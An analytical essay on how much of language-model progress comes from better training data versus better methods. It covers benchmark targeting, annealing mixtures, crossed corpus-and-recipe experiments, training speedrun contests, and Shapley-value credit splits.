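Rewriting ARC and HellaSwag in MMLU's format gave the newer models a lead on both benchmarks, which should not have happened if the models had memorised MMLU questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models are mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and do not necessarily know more. They report that the problem extends to five other benchmarks and to 36 instruction and chat models.

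Their experiments also show how much compute this kind of practice can appear to save. Without it, the older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU at about 10^22 FLOP. After training on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10^20, a factor of 17 less. That factor is correct for the compute needed to do better than guessing on MMLU, but the examples did not make the models 17 times as efficient at learning in general.

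### What remains of the compute multiplier

Taken at face value, the result leaves almost no gain from better methods or data on these two benchmarks after November 2023. A second measure gives a similar result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve through the best scores at each level of compute, first for the older models alone and then for all 56. The area between the two curves shrank sixfold after the common training. That area is measured on a chart of scores, so the reduction doesn't mean that a yearly compute multiplier should be divided by six.

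There are three reasons not to conclude that software progress had stopped. The first is that developers trained many newer models past the compute-optimal point, which hides some of the improvement in their training recipes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B and took similar compute to train. The re-estimated scaling law predicts that Llama 2 70B should be well ahead, by a margin equivalent to as much as a factor of 6 in compute at the best split between model size and data. Better methods or data must have made up the difference. The factor of 6 is rough because the law comes from much shorter training runs.

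The common training may also have removed differences in real skill. Thirty million tokens from other tests can't teach a model much of what MMLU tests, so the MMLU result is good evidence that the lead came from format. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model some mathematics, so newer models may really have been better at it before the older ones caught up. The experiment can't distinguish this from practice with GSM8K-style questions.

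Third, the findings cover only models with at most 70 billion parameters, released up to 2024. They don't show how much of the progress since then, including the progress in reasoning models that dominates the MIRI estimate, comes from practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also doubt some measures of data quality. DCLM-Baseline's filter selects pages that resemble instructions with answers, so part of that corpus's advantage over others may come from containing more practice for the tests. If so, the multipliers for filtered corpora are less general than they look, although filtering also helped in experiments with cloze-style tests.

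### What happens during annealing

Developers often put their most targeted material at the end of pretraining, in a stage called annealing or mid-training. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe the procedure for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and code are public. For the version with 7 billion parameters, it went as follows:

1. Train on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. The learning rate rises for the first 2,000 steps and then falls slowly.
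2. Switch to a new mixture. It contains the best web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia, questions with answers, and mathematics, much of it synthetic.
3. Train on 50 billion tokens of this mixture while the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero.
4. Go back to the end of step 1 and repeat the stage twice with the text in a different order. Then average the parameters of the three resulting models.

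The three annealing runs together used about 4% of the model's training tokens. Walsh and colleagues say the annealing stage takes 5–10% of training compute across the model family.

Annealing changes both the training method and the data. The method changes are the falling learning rate and the averaging of the three models, and the data change is the new mixture. Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss even if the text stays the same, because large steps keep carrying the parameters past their best values and smaller ones let them settle. To separate the effects of method and data, a researcher can anneal two copies of the same model with the same falling learning rate, one on the old mixture and one on the new. The difference between the two copies is the effect of the data. The difference between the old-mixture copy and the model before annealing is the effect of the schedule and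 a little extra training.

Comparing scores before and after annealing can't alone separate the effect of new data from the effect of lowering the learning rate. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that a multilingual model scored 8.4% on GSM8K after the main stage of training, 6.7% after a stage that taught it to use longer texts, and 23.5% after annealing. The annealing mixture contained more mathematics, and the developers had used GSM8K to monitor performance in this phase. Most of the jump probably comes from the added mathematics, but the published scores don't show how much the score would have risen anyway as the learning rate fell.

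In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and increased the share of specialised sources at the end of the run. Compared with keeping the original mixture, this raised scores by up to 6.9 points on MMLU, 8.3 on GSM8K and 6.2 on HumanEval, a programming test. The resulting model rivalled Llama 2 7B, which was trained on twice as many tokens. That suggests a compute multiplier of about 2 on these tests, though the two models also differ in other ways.

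The 6.9-point gain on MMLU nearly equals the 7-point lead that newer models had over older ones at equal compute in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. So a change to the last part of training can produce a difference about as large as the one between two generations of models. This doesn't prove that annealing caused the lead, because the newer models' developers had changed other things too.

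### Small models gain the most

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta annealed two models on the training questions that accompany GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. On questions kept out of training, the model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the model with 405 billion parameters improved negligibly. Meta attributes this to the larger model's ability to work out what a question requires without special practice. The larger model may also have had less room to improve.

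If this pattern is general, the multiplier for test practice is large for small models and close to 1 for the largest. Test practice could then distort catch-up estimates more than frontier estimates, because catch-up trends are fitted to the models that reached a given score with the least compute, and these are often small. Scher checks his trend against a case in which a smaller model overtook a larger one. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model reasons at length before answering, but the two models' base versions also scored similarly, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the elevenfold saving would remain on unfamiliar tasks.

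Meta left the training questions of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for its released models to measure their abilities fairly. Walsh and colleagues included the GSM8K training questions in theirs. These made up only 2.7 million of the nearly 11 billion tokens in their mathematics collection, but the collection also held billions of tokens of synthetic problems. Both choices are legitimate, but a record that lists only compute, date and score does not show which one a developer made.

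A developer can also target a benchmark without training on any of its questions. To judge a small dataset, Meta annealed a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters for 40 billion tokens. This takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.3% of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. Walsh and colleagues used a similar technique called micro-annealing. Such tests take so little compute that a developer can try many sources and keep the ones that raise the scores. After enough rounds of selection, the mixture will suit the benchmarks even if every source in it is ordinary text.

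Targeting also happens earlier in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a way to build the main web corpus in which the best pages in each of 24 topics appear several times. In one example, the developers discarded the bottom 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. Removing the annealing stage from a comparison would therefore not remove all the effects of selection. Outsiders can't attempt that comparison for most leading models because, as *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) notes, the developers do not disclose their mixtures or the experiments behind them.

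### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Benchmarks test mathematics, programming and knowledge because people want models that are good at these things. If a developer adds mathematics to the training mixture and the model gets better at mathematics, its users benefit. On this view, a corpus that matches the tests is a better corpus, and the multiplier is real. Scher makes a related argument about his index, which heavily weights recent tests of AI agents. He admits that this puts older models at a disadvantage, because nobody was training for such tasks two years earlier. But someone who wants to know how cheaply a developer will be able to match a current model cares about current tasks.

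The reply works if the gain carries over from the test questions to the wider skill. Filtering experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much does. Their filter had a multiplier of 4.7 when it targeted the final tests. When it targeted 39 other benchmarks, it only matched DCLM-Baseline's filter, which implies a multiplier of about 2.6, or roughly 60% of the original gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of that gain may still come from practice, because the 39 benchmarks include question types like those in the ten final tests.

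Ability also transfers unevenly between subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Newer models are uneven too. Epoch AI reported on its *AI software progress* page in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An efficiency estimate would therefore favor OpenAI if it were based on mathematics and Anthropic if it were based on software engineering.

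Some evidence suggests that the combined score measures more than practice. It correlates closely (R² = 0.85) with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which the research organisation METR estimates by timing human experts. A model that had only learned to pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test couldn't complete programming tasks that take experts hours. But developers train for programming tasks too, and both measures have risen steadily over time, so they would correlate even if part of the benchmark gain did not carry over to other tasks.

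Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make people slightly more sceptical of fast progress, "but not by that much", because models do generalise to some extent. He says he can't be more precise. A commenter on Scher's post raised both targeting and contamination, and Scher agreed that they were important limitations. Neither Ho nor Scher subtracts a specific amount for targeting.

New questions are a better test, but only if they are new to every model being compared. A benchmark from 2026 can show whether a 2025 model is really better than a 2023 model, because neither developer could have trained on it or used it to choose data. Once developers have seen the benchmark, it no longer compares their later models fairly with earlier ones. The headline rates in both benchmark-based estimates combine tests released before and after a model, so they don't isolate the comparison on questions that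 are new to every model.

Even unseen questions can favour newer models if the format is familiar. The newer models studied by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues pulled ahead on ARC and HellaSwag when the questions were changed to multiple-choice, and a freshly written multiple-choice exam would probably give them the same advantage. Researchers can reduce this advantage by first training all the models on the same practice data, or by testing the same knowledge in several formats. If a newer model's lead survives both new questions and a change of format, the compute multiplier calculated from that lead is much more likely to apply outside the test.

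## What happens when corpora and model recipes are varied independently?

The most direct way to separate data from methods is to train old model recipes on new corpora and new recipes on old corpora. Patel and Han (2026) did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Better corpora cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The study's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Evidence from public training contests at similar scales suggests the figure for recipes may be too low.

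### The design

For each year, Patel and Han picked one openly published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule, normalization (which rescales the numbers passing between layers) and positional encoding (which marks the order of the tokens). The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which a trained filter selected from a much larger crawl.

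The experiment then had four steps:

1. Combine recipes and corpora from different years, with the same tokenizer throughout and a tuned learning rate.
2. Train the combinations at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.
3. Test the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and repeat runs with different random seeds to reduce noise.
4. Convert the differences in score into compute multipliers.

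At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP pays for a model with about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion training tokens.

GPT-2 was trained on 2019 text and OLMo-2 on much later text, but the historical record has no results for GPT-2's recipe on the later text. The crossed design fills such gaps by training each recipe on each corpus. If OLMo-2 were better only because of its corpus, GPT-2's recipe would do just as well when trained on that corpus.

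Some kinds of progress don't appear in either multiplier. All the models use the same tokenizer, which excludes any gain from better tokenizers, and none is distilled from a teacher model. Patel and Han also chose a suitable model size for each corpus and budget, so no recipe is penalized for a bad split of compute between parameters and tokens. That choice matters little here, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules give similar model sizes at budgets near 10^19 FLOP.

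### What the multipliers mean

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

The joint multiplier of 15 is the yearly figure compounded over six years. It is well below 44, the product of the two separate multipliers, so multiplying them overstates the total. The two kinds of improvement did look mostly independent in their effects on benchmark scores. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in OLMES scores.

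Patel and Han summarise their result as 3.24 times more compute efficiency from data than from model improvements. That number is the data multiplier, 12.0, divided by the model multiplier, 3.7, and it can easily be misread as a ratio of contributions. If better data had halved the compute needed and model improvements had saved nothing, the ratio would be only 2, even though the whole gain came from data. The ratio also depends on the length of the period. Over twelve years at the same rates, the multipliers would be 144 and 13.7, and the ratio would be 10.5.

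Logarithms avoid both problems. The natural logarithm of 12.0 is 2.48 and that of 3.7 is 1.31, so data's share of their sum is 66%, and it would still be 66% after twelve years. Data therefore contributed about twice as much as methods in this experiment, not 3.24 times as much.

The joint rate of 1.57 a year is much lower than the roughly 3-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimate from historical models. It is below the interval in the first version of their paper, which starts at about 1.8-fold a year, and only just inside the wider interval Epoch AI reported in 2026, which starts at 1.5-fold. Over six years, the two rates compound to 15-fold and about 730-fold. Some of the difference could come from gains that the experiment excludes or that appear only in larger models. The historical estimate could also be too high. The two-thirds share describes only the progress measurable in small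 runs, so it can't simply be applied to the historical total.

### When newer isn't better

Two results are exceptions to the general trend. The Pile, a 2020 corpus, scored lower than OpenWebText, and the recipe from GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model with 20 billion parameters, scored lower than GPT-2's.

The results for The Pile depend heavily on the test. The corpus combines web pages with academic papers, computer code, legal documents, Wikipedia and other sources. It sharply lowered WikiText perplexity in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but it was a step backwards on OLMES. When much of a small model's training data is code and legal documents, the model gets less training on the everyday facts and reasoning that easy multiple-choice tests require. The ranking might well be reversed on a programming test.

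The choice of test probably also affects the ranking of recipes, but scale more likely explains GPT-NeoX's ranking. Its developers needed a recipe that would train a 20-billion-parameter model quickly and without failures. Speed and reliability matter little for a 290-million-parameter model when the only measures are FLOP and benchmark scores.

Noise may have contributed too, because converting scores into compute magnifies small errors. Suppose the old recipe gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A multiplier of 3.7 then corresponds to a gain of 2.8 points, and a one-point error would change the multiplier to 2.3 or 5.9. The multiplier for data would be just as sensitive, but it reflects a larger gain, so an error is less likely to reverse the sign of the effect.

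These anomalies also complicate the yearly averages, because the 12-fold gain didn't arrive in equal steps. A study that ended with The Pile would have found that data had got worse. With only one corpus per year, we can't tell whether the best available text had got worse or only the corpus chosen to represent the year.

### Larger models and larger corpora

Patel and Han expect better filtering to matter less for larger models, because these have more capacity for mediocre text and would have to repeat a strictly filtered corpus many times. They add that frontier models may be trained up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum, which increases the need for text.

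In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filters kept about half of the text, and DCLM-Baseline's full procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for many epochs on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, and measured loss on three other corpora. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never looked likely to match the loss of models trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, training on unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions.

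Even adding deliberately corrupted text did little lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words randomly shuffled, and large models trained for long enough did better on most of these mixtures than on the data without shuffled documents. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, as when a shuffled sentence about the capital of France puts "Paris" near "France".

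This supports the direction of Patel and Han's argument, but the reversal may be far off. Mohri and colleagues predict that the full 240-trillion-token crawl could overtake RefinedWeb's filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A very strict filter can start to hurt results at much less compute. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training only on the top quality tier made results worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because the model had used up the good text. The point at which a filter starts to hurt depends on how much text it leaves.

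There is also reason to expect a larger data gain at larger budgets, where runs can need more tokens than the old corpus contains. A compute-optimal run at 10^19 FLOP uses 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the old corpus is never too small in this experiment. The next table shows results for larger runs, calculated with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data.

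| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens processed | Passes through OpenWebText | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 5.8 billion | 0.6 | 5.8 billion |
| 10^21 | 58 billion | 6 | 50 billion |
| 10^23 | 580 billion | 64 | 145 billion |

At 10^23 FLOP, a developer limited to OpenWebText would lose about three quarters of the value of the tokens processed. According to the re-estimated scaling law, a corpus of the same quality with enough fresh text would reduce the compute needed by a factor of roughly 3 to 5. In a crossed experiment at that budget, this reduction would count as a gain from the newer corpora, on top of any gain from quality.

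As scale increases, the part of the data gain that comes from selecting good pages therefore probably shrinks, while the part that comes from having more pages grows. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) raises the same problem for experiments on data mixtures. When a good source is small, a model repeats it more times as the budget grows, so a comparison at a small budget can favour a mixture that does badly at a larger one.

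The choice of corpora also limits how far the result generalizes to other data. Most are selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain mainly reflects better extraction and selection of existing web pages. The experiment did not test whether synthetic text can extend a corpus without making models worse. It also did not include expert-written examples or reinforcement-learning environments, which developers add after pretraining.

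### Did methods mainly make larger runs possible?

Patel and Han argue that model research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, and that reaching the same performance with less compute was secondary. They therefore don't conclude from their numbers that model research was unimportant. For support, they link to Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which describes architecture research as removing successive bottlenecks.

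One of Millidge's examples is QK norm, a change to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. Attention compares lists of numbers, and in large models the resulting scores can grow until training becomes unstable. QK norm rescales the lists before the comparison. According to Millidge, this has little effect on the loss of small models but is vital for stable training at scale. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would therefore give QK norm a multiplier close to 1.

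Other improvements save resources that a count of training FLOP leaves out. Grouped-query attention reduces how much stored information a model must read for each token it writes, which makes long texts practical. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more knowledge without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run it. Millidge estimates that the largest such models have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter for each token.

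Whether a new recipe appears to save compute or to make more of it usable depends partly on the scale at which one measures. If an old recipe stops improving at 10^24 FLOP, no amount of extra compute lets it match a newer recipe at that budget, so the newer recipe's compute multiplier has no upper limit. At 10^19 FLOP, the same two recipes might differ by only a few percent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this kind of gain with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25.

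It is an open question how much of the progress in methods was of this kind. Patel and Han's experiment can't answer it, because none of their runs was large enough for an old recipe to break down. GPT-3 also limits the claim, because it had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and OpenAI trained it successfully with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The bottlenecks in the 2019 recipe therefore didn't prevent successful training at that scale, though they may have made it less efficient.

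The argument is stronger for abilities that OLMES doesn't test. In one set of experiments with fixed training data, combining three or more small architectural choices from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen models reduced performance on long texts by up to 47%. Loss on short texts did not reveal the problem, and these architectures would have scored equally well on a benchmark of short questions.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

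The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides an independent check on the figure for methods. Contributors compete to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on the web corpus FineWeb as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. The main track is limited to about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Everyone uses the same corpus, so none of the improvement comes from better text.

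The starting code, which reproduces GPT-2's recipe, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction. Most of the reduction came from doing fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips account for only a factor of about 1.1, although the operation counts behind this figure are estimates.

Anthropic's model Claude sorted the records into categories. Changes to the architecture, such as to activation functions and skip connections, accounted for the largest part of the gain. The classification is rough because many records combined several changes but each received only one label.

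A separate classification of the ideas by origin helps explain the contest's fast progress. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore came from adopting techniques that researchers already knew. The Muon optimizer, invented early in the contest, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

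The starting recipe dates from 2019, so it is more sensible to spread the 31-fold gain over seven years. That gives about 1.6-fold a year in operations, which is still faster than the 1.24-fold that Patel and Han found. If the gain had taken place in under two years, the yearly rate would be above 6-fold.

The dates can be matched more closely. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), contributors had cut the record to about 3 minutes by January 2025, the month Walsh and colleagues published the OLMo-2 paper. The contest had therefore achieved a 15-fold gain by then, compared with a 3.7-fold gain for Patel and Han's newest recipe from a similar starting recipe.

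Several differences could explain the gap. Speedrunners tune every detail for one model size and one target, whereas OLMo-2's developers needed a recipe that stayed stable in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some speedrun tricks may be useless elsewhere, although the gains look similar when contributors apply the tricks to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The contest also measures loss on held-out text from the training corpus, while Patel and Han score models' answers to questions.

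Other estimates are closer to Patel and Han's. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes judges from the literature that training-efficiency improvements of this kind have probably amounted to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He excludes data, longer contexts, and hardware-specific optimizations, and treats the adoption of the transformer separately. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also imply about 30% a year at small scales between 2019 and 2023.

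The speedrun's 15-fold gain is best read as an upper estimate of what methods could save at this scale by early 2025, and the 3.7-fold gain as what one widely used recipe did save. With data's multiplier held at 12, data's share of the combined gain, measured in logs, is 66% using the 3.7-fold figure and 48% using the 15-fold figure. Data accounts for a large part of the gain either way, but it accounts for most of it only if each year's methods are represented by a typical published recipe rather than the best one people could assemble.

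### Contests that allow new corpora

A second contest, the nanochat leaderboard, lets participants change the training text as well as the methods. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, runs nanochat, an open project for training small language models. The leaderboard records the time needed to match the largest version of GPT-2 on CORE, the 22-task score from the DataComp-LM study. A run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, four times as much as Patel and Han's largest run.

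| Record in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Speed-up over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starting point | 3.04 | — |
| Early February | Less precise arithmetic (8-bit) | 2.91 | 1.04 |
| February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05 |
| March | FineWeb-Edu replaced by NVIDIA's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| Later in March | Several changes to methods | 1.80 | 1.12 |

The new corpus gave the largest single improvement, larger than the three method changes combined, which amount to a factor of 1.24. At the rate Patel and Han found for data, a gain of 1.37 would take about nine months.

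According to Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, he had already tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo's corpus, and each attempt made the results worse. A table of records leaves out such failures, so it overstates what a typical change of corpus achieves. DCLM scored worse than FineWeb-Edu even on CORE, a metric that DCLM's own developers introduced. One possible reason is that Karpathy had tuned nanochat's other settings on FineWeb-Edu, and a new corpus may need different settings to perform its best.

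The benchmark is noisy too. Seven identical runs on ClimbMix scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. The average was 0.2571, compared with 0.2602 for the single reported run behind the previous record. Part of ClimbMix's 1.37-fold speed-up in reaching the target may therefore come from accepting a slightly weaker model. The March record also used a smaller model, with 24 layers instead of 26.

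The last row has the opposite problem. An automated research program found those improvements on a 12-layer model, and they carried over to the 24-layer one. The average CORE score over five runs was 0.2690, well above the target. Karpathy could have shortened training further, but he also wanted to keep the loss on held-out text at least as low as in the ClimbMix record. Judged by CORE alone, the methods shortened training by more than a factor of 1.12.

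Older comparisons with GPT-2 are harder to interpret. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) reports that the cost of matching the model fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, but he attributes the drop to hardware, software, algorithms and data together. Training on FineWeb-Edu has also matched GPT-2's HellaSwag scores with about a third of the original tokens for the largest version and a tenth for the smallest. But OpenAI never published the number of training tokens, and GPT-2 probably trained on its small corpus many times over. Some of the saving in tokens comes from replacing repeated text with fresh text, so better pages account for only part of it.

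Slowrun, the contest with only 100 million training tokens, fixes the data and leaves compute unconstrained, the reverse of the usual setup. Its 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency comes from methods, but it requires extra compute, so it can't be used as a compute multiplier.

| Evidence | What stays fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, newer corpora | Tokenizer and compute budget | 12.0 in compute |
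| Patel and Han, newer recipes | Tokenizer and compute budget | 3.7 in compute |
| NanoGPT speedrun, to January 2025 | Corpus, hardware and approximate model size | 15 in time |
| nanochat, change to ClimbMix | Hardware and most of the recipe | 1.37 in time |
| Slowrun | Corpus of 100 million tokens | 12.9 in data |

### What a decisive experiment would need

No independent replication of Patel and Han's experiment seems to have been published. One would be useful partly because Patel had already called data the real driver of progress in *The sample efficiency black hole*, which appeared a few months before the experiment. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but choosing recipes, corpora and benchmarks requires judgement, and other researchers might choose differently.

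Experiments at larger compute budgets matter most. A full grid at 10^22 FLOP would be expensive, but the four combinations of oldest and newest recipe with oldest and newest corpus would be informative on their own. Five runs of each would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about two thirds of GPT-3's training compute. Smaller runs at several budgets would show whether each multiplier rises or falls with scale. Researchers should include one old corpus large enough to avoid repetition. Otherwise, they couldn't tell the benefit of better text from the benefit of more text.

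A replication should tune each recipe's learning rate, batch size and weight decay at every scale and for every corpus. It could also include two recipes per year, a typical published one and the best combination of techniques known at the time. The gap between 3.7 and 15 suggests that the choice between them could change the answer more than anything else in the design.

The tests should cover programming, mathematics, long texts and general knowledge, in both multiple-choice and cloze formats. Giving all the models the same practice questions first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would reduce the advantage of corpora that resemble the tests. Patel and Han rejected loss on a fixed text because their corpora differ, but a reader of their article asked for perplexity results. These would be a useful addition if they came from several kinds of text.

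OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its base models on the same held-out material from its private codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Private code is less likely to appear in a public corpus, which limits contamination. A test on code would still favour any corpus with a large share of code, so it could supplement other tests but not replace them.

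Finally, small differences take many more runs to detect than large ones. The standard deviation across nanochat's seven identical runs was about 0.005 on CORE. With that much variation, researchers would need about 17 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.005, and four or five of each for a difference of 0.01. The large gain from data is therefore fairly easy to detect, but the smaller changes from one year's recipe to the next can easily be missed.

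## How can credit be divided when data and methods interact?

In Patel and Han's experiment, newer corpora alone gave a 12.0-fold compute gain and newer recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. These multiply to about 44, but the joint gain was only about 15, so the two gains seem to overlap by a factor of about 3. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the joint gain ranges from 52%, if the overlap is credited to recipes, to 92%, if it is credited to data.

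### Why points can add when multipliers don't multiply

The overlap seems to conflict with the roughly additive scores in Patel and Han's grid of 49 combinations, where the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance. If every combination's score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and at the same rate, adding points to a score would be equivalent to multiplying compute, and the joint multiplier would be 44.

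The lines are probably not parallel. Whatever recipe and corpus they use, very small models do little better than guessing, so the lines should start close together and spread apart as compute grows. In the hypothetical example below, every combination scores 30 points at 10^17 FLOP and then gains a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The slopes reproduce the two separate multipliers.

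| Combination | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Compute needed to score 38 (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old corpus | 38.0 | 10^19 | 1 |
| New recipe, old corpus | 41.2 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 3.7 |
| Old recipe, new corpus | 47.4 | 8.3 × 10^17 | 12 |
| New recipe, new corpus | 50.6 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 17 |

The points add up exactly (3.2 + 9.4 = 12.6), but the joint multiplier is 17. A model with both improvements matches the old score at such a small budget that neither improvement adds many points there.

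Noise may also contribute. Patel and Han ran each of the 49 combinations only once, and the 12% of variance that the sum doesn't explain includes noise as well as interaction. Their error bars, which cover one standard deviation, put the joint gain between about 11 and 20, but the product of the separate gains is 26 even when both are at the low ends of their ranges. Patel and Han acknowledge that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Still, noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

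### Averaging over both orders

An analyst can divide the joint gain by imagining that developers made the two changes one at a time. If the corpus changes first, data gets credit for 12.0 and methods get the remaining 15/12.0, or 1.25. If the recipe changes first, methods get 3.7 and data gets 15/3.7, or 4.1. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory, averages the two credits each factor receives.

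Because compute gains are factors, the average is best taken in logarithms. The calculation is arithmetic on Patel and Han's figures, not a result they report:

- Data: ½ × [ln 12.0 + ln(15/3.7)] = ½ × (2.485 + 1.400) = 1.942, a factor of about 7.0.
- Methods: ½ × [ln 3.7 + ln(15/12.0)] = ½ × (1.308 + 0.223) = 0.766, a factor of about 2.15.

The two factors multiply to 15, so nothing is left over. The next table compares this split with three others.

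| Who gets credit for the overlap | Data | Methods | Data's log-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Methods | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Half each (Shapley value) | 7.0 | 2.15 | 72% |
| Each in proportion to its separate gain | 5.9 | 2.5 | 66% |

Data gets more than half under every rule, but its lead over methods is negligible if methods get the whole overlap.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) sets these out for machine learning. The shares must add up to the total, a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing, and two factors with identical effects must get equal credit. If an analyst adds two performance measures together, each factor's credit on the combined measure must equal the sum of its credits on the two.

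These conditions make the split consistent, but it doesn't describe what happened historically. Developers improved corpora and recipes at the same time rather than in either of the imagined orders. The split also depends on the unit. Averaging the multipliers instead of their logarithms gives data 80% of the gain.

### A Shapley table for language models

Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide the fall in perplexity from one well-known model to another among four factors: more parameters, more tokens, better use of parameters and better use of tokens. They predicted each fall with their statistical model of the historical record. The table gives the results from the first version of their paper for three starting models. The first two are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The LSTM is a recurrent network that better retains information from earlier in the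 text.

| Change | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

In the first row, scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement and efficiency for 19%. Data scaling is already part of training compute, and data efficiency includes gains from methods, so the sum of the two data columns, 49%, is not the share of progress caused by data.

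The split also changed when Ho and colleagues revised their work. The version they presented at NeurIPS no longer treats parameter efficiency as a separate factor, and the figures for the first row become 50.2% for parameter scaling, 26.0% for data scaling and 24.4% for data efficiency. The Shapley value divides the gains that the fitted formula predicts, so it can't correct a formula that puts a gain in the wrong term.

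### Adding parts and removing parts

Improvements in methods also interact with one another. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They then replaced the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together. The individual results predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

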